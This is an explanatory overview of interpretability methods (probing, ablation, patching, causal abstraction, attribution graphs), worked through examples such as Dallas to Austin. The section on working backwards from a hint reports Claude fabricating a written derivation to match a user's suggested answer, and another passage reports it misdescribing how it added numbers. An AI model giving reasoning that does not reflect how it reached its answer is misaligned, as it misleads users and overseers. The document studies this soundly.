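A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could memorise almost any set of labels, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. In the Dallas case, the control would assign each city to a random state. If a probe learned the random states about as well as the real ones, its success with the real ones would be poor evidence that the language model represents Texas.

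*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. If selectivity is low, the probe may have relied on something else. Selectivity is best treated as a rough check, though, for two reasons. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the same probes read a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike a real language task, since a lookup table of words and labels would solve it.

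A probe can also pick up a property that is correlated with the intended one. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give the example of a probe for grammatical category that depends on word identity, because many words nearly always belong to one category. They propose instead predicting the activations from several properties at once and measuring how much worse the prediction gets without each one. This separates correlated properties better, but it doesn't show what the network does with them.

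The logit lens avoids part of the problem because it requires no additional training, so it can't learn geography itself. But it doesn't show that the model uses the concept either. "Texas" might score highly after "Dallas" just because it often follows that word in text.

A network may represent a property that plays no part in its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. A probe could still tell past from present in the networks' activations, with 82.8% accuracy in one typical case. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on ordinary sentences, and guessing would score 50%.

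Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained networks of the same design on ordinary sentences but started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which was still above chance. In separate experiments with artificial data, networks retained information about properties that varied randomly with respect to the task.

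These networks were much smaller than today's language models and had a different design, but the problem is probably worse for language models. Information about Texas would often help a model continue text about Dallas, whether the next sentence concerns the weather, taxes or a football team. The model may therefore represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas", even when asked who the city's mayor is. So researchers could find a representation of Texas during the capital question even if the model reached its answer by the shortcut.

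### Removing what a probe reads

Two studies from 2026 measured the gap between what researchers can decode from a model's activations and what affects its answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and had it reply "True" or "False". They used an existing probe direction that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in the activations at one layer. They then used a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations at that layer into 16,384 simpler features.

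They ranked these features in two ways: by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. The researchers then removed selected features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped:

- Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54.
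- Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%.
- Removing random features flipped 1%.

The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips don't reflect a general breakdown. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe flipped fewer answers but shifted the probe's reading more, by 24% against 5% for the shared features. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, removing the shared features still flipped more answers, but the gap was narrower, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

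The probe did find something the model uses. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, and removing 16 features chosen partly by how active they were flipped almost as many. But the probe's accuracy did not indicate how large this effect would be or which features produced it. These results come mainly from one layer of one model.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report an even smaller effect. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a problem correctly. Probes trained on one model could predict this for other models with an average accuracy of 66%. Removing the part of the activations that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5% of answers.

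This is weaker evidence than it appears. Always guessing the more common outcome would score 62.9%, so the probes had found little to begin with. The 1.5% also comes from only five of the 800 problems, the ones that all 14 models in the main group had solved. Removal changed 5.5% of answers on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved. A network also has no obvious need to use a forecast of its own success to answer a question, whereas it can't find the capital in two steps without first identifying Texas.

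### Baselines for options the model didn't choose

Researchers can easily read too much into a probe, especially when they claim that a model considered an option it then rejected. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) proposes that anyone making such a claim should first measure how much a decoder could recover from the prompt, the model's choice and the list of candidates alone. In the paper's experiments on Google's Gemma 4 31B, several promising measurements turned out to have simpler explanations.

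The model read descriptions of small mazes and chose a first move, A or B. Sion wanted to know whether the model's activations just before the answer represented the path it was about to reject. Sion originally planned to look for the end point of that path, but in a pilot set of 300 mazes the end point was always the place with the lowest reward listed in the prompt, so a decoder could have found it by comparing the rewards.

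The revised target was the place two steps along the rejected path. The probe had to pick this place from six candidates in each of two related mazes. It got both right for 2.0% of pairs, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing, while a simple decoder that used only features of the text and the model's choice got both right for 19.5%. In follow-up tests, the probe couldn't reliably identify even places named in the prompt, so its failure didn't show that the information was absent.

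A better probe found the target in both mazes 69% of the time. However, each maze had only two places at that depth, one on each path. A decoder that identified the place on the chosen path and then picked the other one scored 82%. The better probe might have worked the same way, which would require no information about the rejected path beyond the names of the candidates.

Sion then built pairs of mazes that differed only in how the rejected path continued. The choice, the candidates and the vectors representing the candidates stayed the same. A probe identified the rejected path's continuation 52.1% of the time, which is not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. The same kind of probe identified the chosen path's continuation 75.6% of the time. Sion treats the chance-level result as a failure to detect the rejected path with one method, not as proof that the model didn't represent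 it.

The dinner request has the same pitfalls. The word "peanut" is in the request, so reading "peanut" from the activations may reflect the guest's allergy and not the contents of satay. A probe for "dish A is unsafe" could just be detecting that the model is about to answer B, since it has then presumably ruled out A. A fairer test would give the guest allergies to both peanuts and shellfish, and make dish A satay in one request and prawn toast in the other. Both requests would mention the same allergens and call for B. If the readout changed from peanuts to shellfish, including for dishes not in the probe's training data, neither the list of allergies nor the answer could explain the change.

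## Changing an intermediate concept to see whether the answer changes

Researchers can read some concepts from a model's activations. To test whether an answer depends on one of these concepts, they change the concept's representation during the forward pass, for instance from Texas to California, and see what the model answers.

### Patching and ablation

Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain it with sentences about the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For the Dallas question, the steps would be:

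1. Ask the model for the capital of the state containing Oakland, and save the vector at one position after one layer.
2. Ask about Dallas, but when the network reaches the same position and layer, put the saved vector in place of the new one.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally and record the answer.

This replaces everything the vector carries, including any trace of the city's name. A narrower patch changes only how far the vector extends along one direction:

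patched vector = h + (s − p)v

Here v is the direction, with length 1, h is the vector in the Dallas run, p is how far h extends along v, and s is how far the saved Oakland vector does. Ablation removes something instead of replacing it. The simplest version sets the extent along v to zero:

ablated vector = h − pv

To measure the result, Makelov and colleagues compare the model's scores for two answers before and after the change:

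effect = 1 − (gap after the change ÷ gap before it)

For the Dallas question, the gap is the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". An effect of 0% means the gap didn't change, and an effect above 100% means "Sacramento" now scores higher than "Austin".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that vectors have two entries and that v is (0.6, 0.8), which points from California toward Texas. The Dallas vector is (2, 1) and the Oakland vector is (1, −2), so p is 2 and s is −1. Suppose also that the later layers compute the gap by adding a vector's two entries.

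| Run | Vector | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, unchanged | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Dallas, with v patched from Oakland | (0.2, −1.4) | −1.2 |
| Dallas, with v ablated | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 |
| Oakland, unchanged | (1, −2) | −1 |
| Oakland, with v patched from Dallas | (2.8, 0.4) | 3.2 |

Patching the Dallas run has an effect of 1 − (−1.2 ÷ 3), or 140%. "Austin" is about 20 times as likely as "Sacramento" before the patch, but "Sacramento" is about three times as likely as "Austin" after it. Ablation has an effect of 93% and makes the two almost equally likely.

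### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

In the table's example, ablation tests whether the state is necessary, and the model's strong preference for "Austin" disappears without it. Patching the Dallas run tests whether changing the state is enough to redirect the answer, and here it is.

Mediation concerns how the input affects the answer. Changing the city from Dallas to Oakland lowers the gap by 4, from 3 to −1. Changing only the direction v lowers it by 4.2. Changing the city but keeping v at its Dallas value raises the gap by 0.2. In this example, v carries all of the city's influence toward "Sacramento", and the rest of the vector has a slight effect in the opposite direction. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), patching follows the same logic as causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues used in 2020 to trace gender bias through the layers of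 a transformer.

An internal state can be necessary for the model's answer without mediating the city's influence on it. If researchers removed the network's representation of the word "capital", the model would probably stop answering "Austin". But that representation is the same whether the question mentions Dallas or Oakland, so it can't explain why the two answers differ. An internal state can also be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, because the network may have another route to the same answer.

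### What it takes to play the role of Texas

Even a patch that changes the answer might not have changed the network's internal representation of Texas. The saved vector could have carried "Oakland", or "Sacramento" if the network had already worked out the answer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes precise the claim that an internal state plays the role of Texas.

Researchers start with a simple algorithm that might describe the network. For the Dallas question, its three variables would be the city, the state and the capital, where the city determines the state and the state determines the capital. Researchers then propose an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network and specifies which activations there count as each value, such as Texas or California for the state.

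Researchers test the alignment with interchange interventions. They run the algorithm on a base input, Dallas, but set the state variable to California, the value it would have for a source input, Oakland. The algorithm then outputs "Sacramento". They do the same in the network by running it on Dallas and replacing the activations aligned with the state variable with those from Oakland. If the algorithm and the network give the same output under every intervention that the alignment covers, the algorithm is a correct, simplified description of the network's causal structure.

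Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of interventions for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an accuracy of around 85% for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, even on inputs unlike those used to find the alignment.

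A high score means little if the interventions are too similar. Researchers could rule out a vector that carries only the city by taking the vector from a prompt about "the capital of the Golden State", which names no city but should still yield "Sacramento". They could rule out a vector that already carries "Sacramento" by patching the vector from the Oakland question into a question about the largest city in Dallas's state, where the answer should become "Los Angeles". If one vector passed all these tests, it would be hard to explain the results without saying that it represents California.

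Interchange interventions can also reveal information that a state carries but the network doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One location holds x + y, but its activations may also correlate with z, in which case a probe could read z there. The location affects the output only through x + y, so patching it wouldn't change the answer the way a different z would.

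### Giving the network a second chance

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) intervened on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon. It tested six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, it excluded questions the model still answered correctly when the song or the word "performer" was left out.

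They first had the models describe their own activations, a method Liu and colleagues later used. The bridge entity was readable at the end of the song title in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. They then blocked attention from the end of the question to that position, seven layers at a time, to see whether the answer changed. In 78 to 97% of correctly answered questions, they detected important information passing between the two positions. This is weaker evidence about Lennon than it sounds, because a case counted if either the blocking or one of two readouts detected a transfer, and blocking cuts off all information at that position, including information about the song.

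Biran and colleagues' main experiment used questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked about each of the two facts separately. They saved a vector from one layer, ran the question again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This technique, called back-patching, gives the network more layers in which to use the information in the vector. Depending on the model and the position, it produced the right answer for 32 to 66% of the failed questions. They conclude that the models often identified the bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to look up the next fact.

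The percentages count a wrong answer as corrected if back-patching worked for any pair of layers. A 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. Back-patching also moves the whole vector without replacing Lennon with someone else, so it supports a claim about timing but doesn't show which concept in the vector mattered.

Failures probably have causes other than lateness. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Yu and colleagues, who found that some errors occur because high layers represent the bridge entity so strongly that it outweighs the answer.

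### The same entity from a different fact

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch, so they knew exactly which facts its training data combined. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only 95% of them.

The model eventually answered all new two-hop questions correctly when both facts came from the 95%, and most of them correctly when only the second fact did. When the second fact came from the other 5%, accuracy stayed near chance.

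The researchers found the bridge entity at layer 5 and replaced its vector with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. The equivalent for Dallas would be to take the vector for Texas from a sentence about the Lone Star State. Late in training, the model could still answer correctly after this replacement. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model wasn't ignoring it. The researchers also replaced the vector at the end of the question with one from a question with a different answer, to make sure the original answer wasn't already stored there.

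Early in training, the same replacement usually failed, even though the model already answered its training questions almost perfectly. At that stage, a lens could find the final answer before the bridge entity had clearly formed, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers. Patching therefore distinguished the early model from the later one, which checking for right answers alone would not have done.

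A further experiment helps explain the failures. When the researchers blocked attention in the top three layers, the model could still recall single facts, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The lower layers can find a single fact for the upper layers to output, but a two-hop question requires the upper layers to do a lookup that starts from an internal representation. Training on separate facts doesn't teach them to do this. The result fits Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that a state suited to producing "Hay" may not work for looking up facts about Hay.

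If this explanation is right, sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should help, because the upper layers could then look up facts as the lower layers do. Sharing weights raised accuracy to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions and to 84% when both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, two models with shared layers scored 74 to 79% and 62 to 66%. The patching results come from one small model with artificial facts, so they show what a two-step mechanism can look like, but they don't show that a model such as Claude has the same one.

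### When the facts are in the prompt

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025), Guo, Zhu and colleagues studied prompts that state both facts, for example that A is the father of B and B is the father of C. The bridge entity B is then in the input, so it isn't an intermediate concept in the strict sense, but the network still has to pick it out. When the prompt also described an unrelated family, three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters guessed between the two possible grandchildren. (The newer models that Detkov and colleagues tested coped with far more distraction.)

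Guo and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five such chains. For about the first 400 training steps, it learned to guess among the five final items. After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. By then each layer had a clear job:

- The first layer copies the name of each parent to the position of the child.
- The second layer finds the child whose parent matches the question and copies that child, the bridge entity, to the end of the prompt.
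- The third layer uses the bridge entity to search again and finds the answer.

Removing all the feed-forward parts hardly changed accuracy, so attention alone was enough for this task. To test whether the route through the bridge entity explained the sudden improvement, the researchers built a model with three adjustable numbers that could learn that route but not the guessing strategy. They report that its training supports their explanation. This is causal evidence about how the ability developed, whereas patching tests what a finished network uses for a particular answer.

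### Backup routes and surviving copies

If a model still answers "Austin" after researchers ablate Texas, it may have used Texas before the ablation, because a backup could have produced the answer afterward. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which ablating one component of a language model activated others that are normally dormant. The shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" could also be a backup.

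Researchers can address this by ablating both routes together, or by holding the other components at their values from the normal run so that they can't compensate. Patching in California may also reveal an influence that ablation misses, if the backup doesn't override it. A reason also doesn't have to be necessary for the action. For example, a child can be a driver's reason for braking even if the driver would have braked for a red light anyway.

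Ablation can also fail to remove its target. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). A probe might read the first copy, and ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second copy. The model's performance after the ablation therefore doesn't show whether it needs y. If later layers use the first copy, the model fails even though y is still there, and if they use the second, it does as well as before even though it depends on y.

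Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far is odd or even. After ablating each probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. The original probes had been 100% and 98.7% accurate, and the new ones were 100% and 98.8% accurate.

The remedy is to keep removing directions and training new probes until no linear probe beats chance. On the odd-or-even task and a task about reordering three items, ablating one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the models' accuracy. Removing the larger sets of directions eliminated 78 to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine out of ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. In one run of the tenth case, a new probe barely beat chance after the removal, yet the model still solved the task. That is much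 better evidence that a model can do a task without a representation than a null result from removing one direction.

Even this method is limited, because in the larger pretrained models only 4 of 16 attempts brought the probe down to chance, and information may remain in a form that no linear probe can read. Still, checking with one new probe takes little compute and would help interpret small effects such as the one Usama and Chang found.

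### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can also produce the predicted answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that takes in a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Its output is always x. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second could have an effect but is always zero.

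If x is 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). We then patch in a run where x is 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5), along the direction halfway between the axes of the first and second values. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give if x were 5, but the third value, which normally carries the number, is still 1. The output changed because the patch turned part of the difference in the first value into a change in the second, which is 0 in both runs.

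Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should name Mary. The researchers searched one feed-forward layer for a direction that carried the order of the two names, choosing the one that best changed the model's answers as intended. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But patching the whole layer increased that preference by 8%, which is odd if the layer normally carries this information. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect later computation, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream did much better on the same checks, reducing the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

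Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and argue that the removal test can wrongly rule out valid directions. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third value carries the number. Patching it from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5, but after the same kind of removal, the output is only 1.8. Wu and colleagues also note that patching along the suspect direction in GPT-2 changed at most 4.2% of the answers, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components are often involved in the same task, so one of them can make a real contribution without changing the answer on its own.

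Wu and colleagues are right that the removal test isn't enough by itself. The result for the whole layer doesn't depend on that test, though, and is still a good reason to doubt the direction. The layer could contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely because similar pairs would then have to exist in a great many layers. For Texas, the safest evidence would come from a direction that researchers had found without searching for the one that best produces "Sacramento", and whose effect matched that of patching the whole vector.

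### Activations that no input would produce

The patched values (3, 2, 1) can't occur when the tiny network runs normally, because the second value is zero for every input. Many interventions create such states, including adding random noise and back-patching, which puts a vector from a late layer where the network would normally have one from an early layer.

A network may fail on such a state just because the state is unusual. In the eight-layer transformer, for instance, the drop in accuracy after adding noise shows that the position mattered, but it doesn't show that the bridge entity did.

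Interchange interventions reduce the problem by using values from real runs. A whole vector copied from another run is one the network can produce, although it may not fit with the rest of the run it is placed in. Researchers can also make an equally large but irrelevant change for comparison. Jiang removed random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4%.

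The dinner request needs particular care because it allows only two answers, so any damage that makes the model less likely to choose B makes A more likely. A menu of ten dishes would be a better test, since a patch that moved the peanuts from one dish to another should change how the model assesses those two dishes but not the other eight.

### Which claims each experiment supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association claims are about what goes together, intervention claims are about what happens when someone changes a state, and counterfactual claims are about what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims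 from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

| Experiment | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Texas with a probe | The activations contain information about Texas | Whether the model uses it |
| Ablating a state on many prompts | Removing the state changes answers on these prompts | Whether it is the only route, and whether the effect holds for other prompts |
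| Patching a state | Changing the state is sufficient to shift answers | Whether the model needs the state |
| Adding a direction to the activations | The direction can be used to control the output | Whether the model itself uses that direction to represent Texas |

Joshi and colleagues recommend closing the last gap by checking that a direction works on new kinds of prompts, doesn't change unrelated concepts, and ideally passes the tests of causal abstraction.

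They class necessity as a counterfactual claim because it concerns whether the model would have given this answer to this prompt without the state. Such claims are hard to test in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. With a network, researchers can rerun the same prompt and change one thing, but they still have to decide what to hold fixed. Without representing Texas, the model may still answer "Austin" if the shortcut from Dallas is left intact, but it may not if researchers block that shortcut.

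## Attribution graphs of individual answers

Researchers must already suspect that the network represents Texas before they can replace it with California. When a question's intermediate steps are less obvious, they might not know what to look for. An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features contributed to one output on one prompt, and by how much. Researchers can trace it back from the answer without deciding in advance which steps to look for.

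### Building the graph

The feed-forward part of each layer is the main obstacle to such tracing because it contains thousands of neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored replacing it with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate the feed-forward part while keeping only a few units active at a time. These units are the features, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas.

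Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and becomes active if its score passes a threshold. It can then add to the imitated feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises two things at once:

loss = error in imitating the feed-forward outputs + penalty for active features

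The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its normalised error was 21.7%.

Replacing the feed-forward parts with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two adjustments. They add error terms that correct the transcoder's errors, so the output matches the original exactly. They also freeze the rescaling steps and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run.

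After these adjustments, one feature's direct effect on another is simple to calculate:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting it to the later one

A feature's score is the sum of the contributions it receives. With invented numbers, the score of a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might break down like this:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
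| Texas | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dallas | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Error term | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

Texas supplies half of the total, and Dallas supplies 13% directly. Dallas also contributes through Texas. If it supplies 80% of the Texas feature's input, that path accounts for another 40% of the total (0.8 × 0.5).

A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Software sums each node's influence on the output over all paths and removes the least influential nodes. The default setting cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

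Researchers then label the remaining features by reading the texts that activate them and the words they promote. They group features that seem to serve the same function on this prompt. The Texas group, for example, includes a feature that responds to Texan law and government, although the question is not about law.

The attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, researchers suppress or activate groups of features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues finalized their feature labels and groups before measuring these effects.

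### The Dallas graph

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some contribution from features for the word "state". Separately, features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promote "Austin", partly through a "say Austin" group. The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" group, bypassing the Texas features.

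Claude normally gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group by setting its features to minus twice their normal activation:

- Suppressing Texas reduced "Austin" to 6%.
- Suppressing Dallas also reduced the activity of the Texas features. The top answers became "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%), which are capitals of other states.
- Suppressing "say a capital" left the Texas features mostly intact, and the top answer became "Texas" (76%).
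- Suppressing "state" made little difference, with "Austin" still at 91%.

Without the "Dallas" features, the model still named a capital, but the wrong one, and without the "say a capital" features, it still gave an answer related to Texas. General damage to the network would be unlikely to cause such specific errors.

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features from prompts about other cities, leaving the word "Dallas" in the prompt. The strengths in the table are multiples of the new features' original activation.

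| City in the other prompt | Features put in place of Texas | Strength | Claude's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

These swaps are good evidence for the content claim, because the answer each time was the capital of the place the researchers had put in. Features for places outside the United States needed much stronger activation, which Lindsey and colleagues suggest is because they fit less naturally into a circuit handling a US state.

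The evidence from the swaps depends on how the features were labelled, though. One feature in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas, so deciding whether a feature represents the state or prepares the model to name its capital is partly a matter of judgement. If some of the California features already made "Sacramento" more likely, part of the swap would have replaced the answer rather than the intermediate step.

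### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the Dallas case, the model uses the intermediate concept immediately. Lindsey and colleagues also found a case where the model used an intermediate concept several words later. When they gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

They had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they put in either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. (Later experiments with the Jacobian lens also swap planned rhymes.)

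The graph for the word "like" is the most useful for judging whether intermediate considerations are the model's reasons. In it, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which promote "like". At that point, "rabbit" is an intermediate concept that the model also represents as a possible ending for a line it has yet to write, and the words in between lead up to it. Unlike the Dallas case, this resembles choosing a means to an end.

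The example also only loosely counts as a step within one forward pass, because the plan lasts for several passes. The network represents "rabbit" at the line break, and the passes that produce the later words retrieve it through attention, without the model writing any reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied rhymes with the same kind of graph in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes their two conditions for planning. The model must predict the word before writing it, and that prediction must causally affect what it writes.

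### A diagnosis behind a question

In another case, the intermediate concept is relevant to what to do next. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. They asked it which one other symptom to ask about. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but Claude's two most likely answers, visual disturbances and protein in the urine, are both signs of it.

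In the graph, the patient's details activate features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next. Those features activate features for other signs of preeclampsia, including the two the model was most likely to name. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders are also active.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile duct and gallbladder disorders. So the model had represented a second explanation of the symptoms, which determined the question once the first was suppressed.

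This case resembles the dinner request more than the Dallas question does. The patient's possible preeclampsia counts in favour of asking about her vision, just as the peanuts in satay count in favour of dish B. But the graph doesn't show whether the model favours the question because the answer would help confirm or rule out preeclampsia, or just names a symptom that texts often mention alongside the condition.

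The same doubt arises in a less clear case, in which Claude suggested asking a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. This question helps distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, and the graph contained features for both. However, the features for loss of blood supply received only weak input from the listed symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions.

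### Working backwards from a hint

An attribution graph can also show that a model's written reasoning is not how it reached its answer. In one problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote out its steps, gave the cosine as 0.8, and arrived at 4.

In the graph for that middle step, features for the user's 4 and for the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted 0.8. The model therefore derived 0.8 from 4, although in the written steps 0.8 is the evidence for 4.

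Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude's written steps consistently ended at the new number. They also gave Claude a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it working out the square root of 64. It reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

Changing the hint would have revealed the model's dependence on it without any graph. The graph also shows how the model used the hint, including a division that does not appear in the text. Checking the written step might not have raised suspicion, since the true cosine (with the angle in radians) is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8.

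A model's stated reason can therefore differ from the consideration that actually produced its answer. The graph establishes that the hint was a cause of the answer, but it doesn't show why the model relied on the hint or whether the hint was a motivating reason in the philosophical sense.

A model can misdescribe its own method even with no hint to follow. Claude added 36 and 59 correctly and, when asked how, said it had carried the 1. The graph showed one path estimating the size of the sum and another finding its last digit from a memorised fact about adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training texts, but learns to do arithmetic by a different process. Its explanation may therefore describe how people usually add.

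### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The cases show that such mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how common they are.

In one case, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Nobody can interpret error terms or trace them further back, so the graph didn't show how the model had recognised the request.

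Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the network moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. A graph for the dinner request could similarly trace the answer to the label of dish B and leave out the peanuts.

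The standard graph also leaves out inactive features. If the peanuts affected the answer mainly by suppressing features that favour dish A, the graph would not show that effect.

Human labelling also introduces errors. Ameisen and colleagues first took one arithmetic feature to represent sums ending in 5, but it represented the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9. They could correct the label by checking the feature on every pair of numbers below 100, but no such complete check exists for a feature about preeclampsia. Features can also be narrower than their labels. Claude completed twelve prompts with "during", and many features seemed to promote that word, but none was active on all twelve.

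Finally, the replacement model may reach the same output by different means than the original model. In the 18-layer model, a feature's influence on another in the graph matched the effect of removing it from the original fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects differed more with each layer, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than single links.

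### Improvements and disputes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of the gap about attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. How strongly one position attends to another depends on a score calculated from the vectors at both. They split each vector into features and wrote the score as a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus error and constant terms. The largest terms show why the network attended where it did.

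For the question about the war, they found features marking the correct answer on the text of option B. The parts of attention that carried "B" to the end of the prompt attended to these features. Suppressing the features on option B and adding them to another option could switch Claude's answer to that option. This explains much more about why Claude answered B than a link between two copies of the letter would, but it doesn't explain how the network worked out which option to mark.

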